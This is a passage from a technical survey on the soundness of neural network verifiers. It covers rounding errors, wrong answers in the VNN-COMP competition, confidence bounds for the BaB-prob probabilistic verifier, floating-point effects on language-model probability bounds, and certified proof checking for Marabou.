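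Outward rounding can be slow. PyRAT supports it only on CPUs, because PyTorch, which it uses on GPUs, does not let a program choose the rounding direction. The CPU version solved only one problem, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time it spends switching between rounding modes. JET runs with outward rounding on a GPU, but it settled only two of the nine problems. Its plain intervals may be too loose for the larger problems, and its translation of a network into constraints grows quickly.

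JET gave no wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Both of its answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network, and it did not declare any network safe. The argument for its soundness depends on the rounding method.

### Wrong answers in the yearly competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP do not know the right answer to most problems in advance. When a tool reports a counterexample, they run the network on it with a standard program, onnxruntime. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that claimed a proof was wrong. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

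In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples. These are the results for the main track, where the last two columns also include claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid:

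| Tool | Solved, strict scoring | Wrong, strict scoring | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox looks for violations by sampling, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as unsound. The other six tools gave 7 wrong answers under strict scoring and 58 with the tolerance, or about one in 200.

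The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong by 433 in total. All of them were claimed proofs, since the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly 433. Some of these proofs may be correct, because a counterexample accepted only because of the tolerance may not violate the exact property.

The error rates are low partly because the competition counts only the errors it can detect. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that attacks have difficulty finding, so any claimed proof on it is false. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers in future scoring. The table describes the tools as they were a year before the next VNN-COMP, scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

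### Integrals that are only estimates

A probabilistic verifier can also make errors when it calculates the probability of each region. These errors are usually tiny for PV's boxes, because software can compute one-dimensional probabilities to many digits. The probabilities of BaB-prob's many-sided regions are harder to compute, and its published results rely on the sampling estimates mentioned in the fourth section.

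Wang and Tsiotras calculate a confidence for each final verdict. Suppose the tool's estimated lower bound exceeds the threshold by ε. With N samples per region (100,000 in their tests), the confidence is

1 − exp( −N·ε² / (2V + 2ε/3) ),

where V is the sum of p·(1 − p) over all regions and p is the lower bound on the probability that an input lies in the region and has the property. This follows from Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account.

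With a threshold of 0.95 and only one region, an estimate of 0.953 gives a confidence of 99.995%, and an estimate of 0.952 gives 98.7%. Splitting increases the noise because every region has its own samples and error. If the same 0.953 is spread over thousands of small regions, V rises from 0.045 to about 0.95, and the confidence falls to 38%. The estimate would then have to be about 0.963 to reach 99.99%. So splits that tighten the bounds can also make the verdict less certain.

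If the confidence is below 99.99%, BaB-prob keeps working until it reaches that level or runs out of time. Wang and Tsiotras count the problem as solved in either case, so a few of their results have lower confidence.

Even the stated confidence is only approximate. The formula requires the true values of p, but the tool uses its estimates. The formula also applies to a single check, whereas BaB-prob checks after every round of splitting and stops once the result is good enough. This makes it more likely that a result passes by chance, as the sixth section explained.

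Running the network itself on 100,000 random inputs would also give a statistical guarantee, without any splitting. BaB-prob's theorem offers more only if the tool can bound each region's probability with certainty.

### What a bound on a language model refers to

BEAVER and similar tools add up token probabilities that the network has computed, so their bounds depend on how the computer rounded those probabilities. Large language models often run in 16-bit formats. One of these, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can store only multiples of 0.125.

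Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with scores of 20.06 and 20, and the probability of each is proportional to e raised to its score. In bfloat16 the first score rounds to 20, and both tokens get a probability of 0.5. If a different order of additions gives 20.07 instead of 20.06, the first score rounds to 20.125 and its token's probability rises to 0.531. Systems that store the final scores more precisely avoid this jump, but rounding in earlier layers can still change the scores.

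The order of the additions is hard to control. Szász and colleagues describe deployed networks as inherently random because parallel hardware can change this order. They study classifiers, but language models depend on the same kind of sums. A server also handles several requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect how the software divides the additions. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token probabilities each time.

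The bound applies only to the probabilities that the verifier recorded on its own computer. To apply it to a running service, we need a limit on how much the service's probabilities can differ from the recorded ones. Suppose the service gives each token at least e^(−δ) times its recorded probability. A response of n tokens then has at least e^(−nδ) times its recorded probability. For responses of 32 tokens, a lower bound of 0.90 on the probability of a good response falls to 0.87 if δ is 0.001, and to 0.65 if δ is 0.01.

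This is the worst case, and real errors probably largely cancel out. Still, a "safe" verdict that barely reaches 0.9 could be lost even with the smaller δ. A "risky" verdict is often more robust. If the verifier has found violations with a total probability of 0.3, that total is still at least 0.22 with the larger δ, well above the 0.1 that the verdict requires.

Proving a limit on δ would require analysing the network's arithmetic layer by layer, which these tools were designed to avoid. Developers could instead run the service with the same hardware, software and batch size as the verifier, provided that the software always adds numbers in the same order. Statistical tests avoid this problem if the tester samples from the service itself, because the samples then include the service's rounding.

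### Proofs that a small program can check

A modern verifier is too large for anyone to prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes an alternative that developers of logical solvers have already used. The verifier produces evidence for its answer, called a proof certificate, and a much simpler program checks the certificate.

Isac and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou, using Farkas' lemma from the third section. Suppose Marabou reports that the running example cannot return 2 or more when z lies between 0.5 and 1.4. In this range x = 2z − 1. The certificate gives the multiplier 2 for the bound z ≤ 1.4. The checker multiplies to get 2z ≤ 2.8, so x ≤ 1.8, which contradicts x ≥ 2. For a larger network, the certificate contains a tree of all the cases, with a list of multipliers for each. Marabou may use rounded arithmetic to find the multipliers,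 because a bad one only causes the checker to reject the certificate.

The first checker was an ordinary C++ program, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers, and used Imandra to prove the checker correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. It covers Marabou's claims about the mathematical function but not the deployed network. For the deployed network, Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step. Sums are then the same in any order unless a number becomes too large to store, and the rounding error has a known limit.

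None of this covers probabilities yet. Komendantskaya wrote in 2025 that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lacked certificates, and that checking them would require formal libraries of probability theory, such as the one for the Rocq theorem prover. The difficulty would depend on the method. For PV, a checker would need a proof for each box, and it would have to confirm that the boxes do not overlap and round outward when adding their probabilities. For BaB-prob, it would also need evidence for the probability of each many-sided solid. For BEAVER, it would have to rerun the language model, so it would no longer be a small program.

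Proof-carrying code keeps a program and its proof in one language so that the two cannot become inconsistent. In Komendantskaya's example, a neural network controls the brakes of a car that is following another car. If v is the relative speed and B is a fixed braking rate, the cars never collide as long as the network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the distance is more than v²/(2B). At a relative speed of 20 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², that distance is 40 m. A network verifier proves that the network brakes this way, and a theorem prover then derives that the cars never collide.

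The Vehicle language from the fifth section supports this division of labour, but in 2025 it could pass claims about networks only to Marabou and the rest of the proof only to Agda. It did not yet include certified checking of Marabou's answers, so a wrong answer from Marabou could still invalidate the whole proof.
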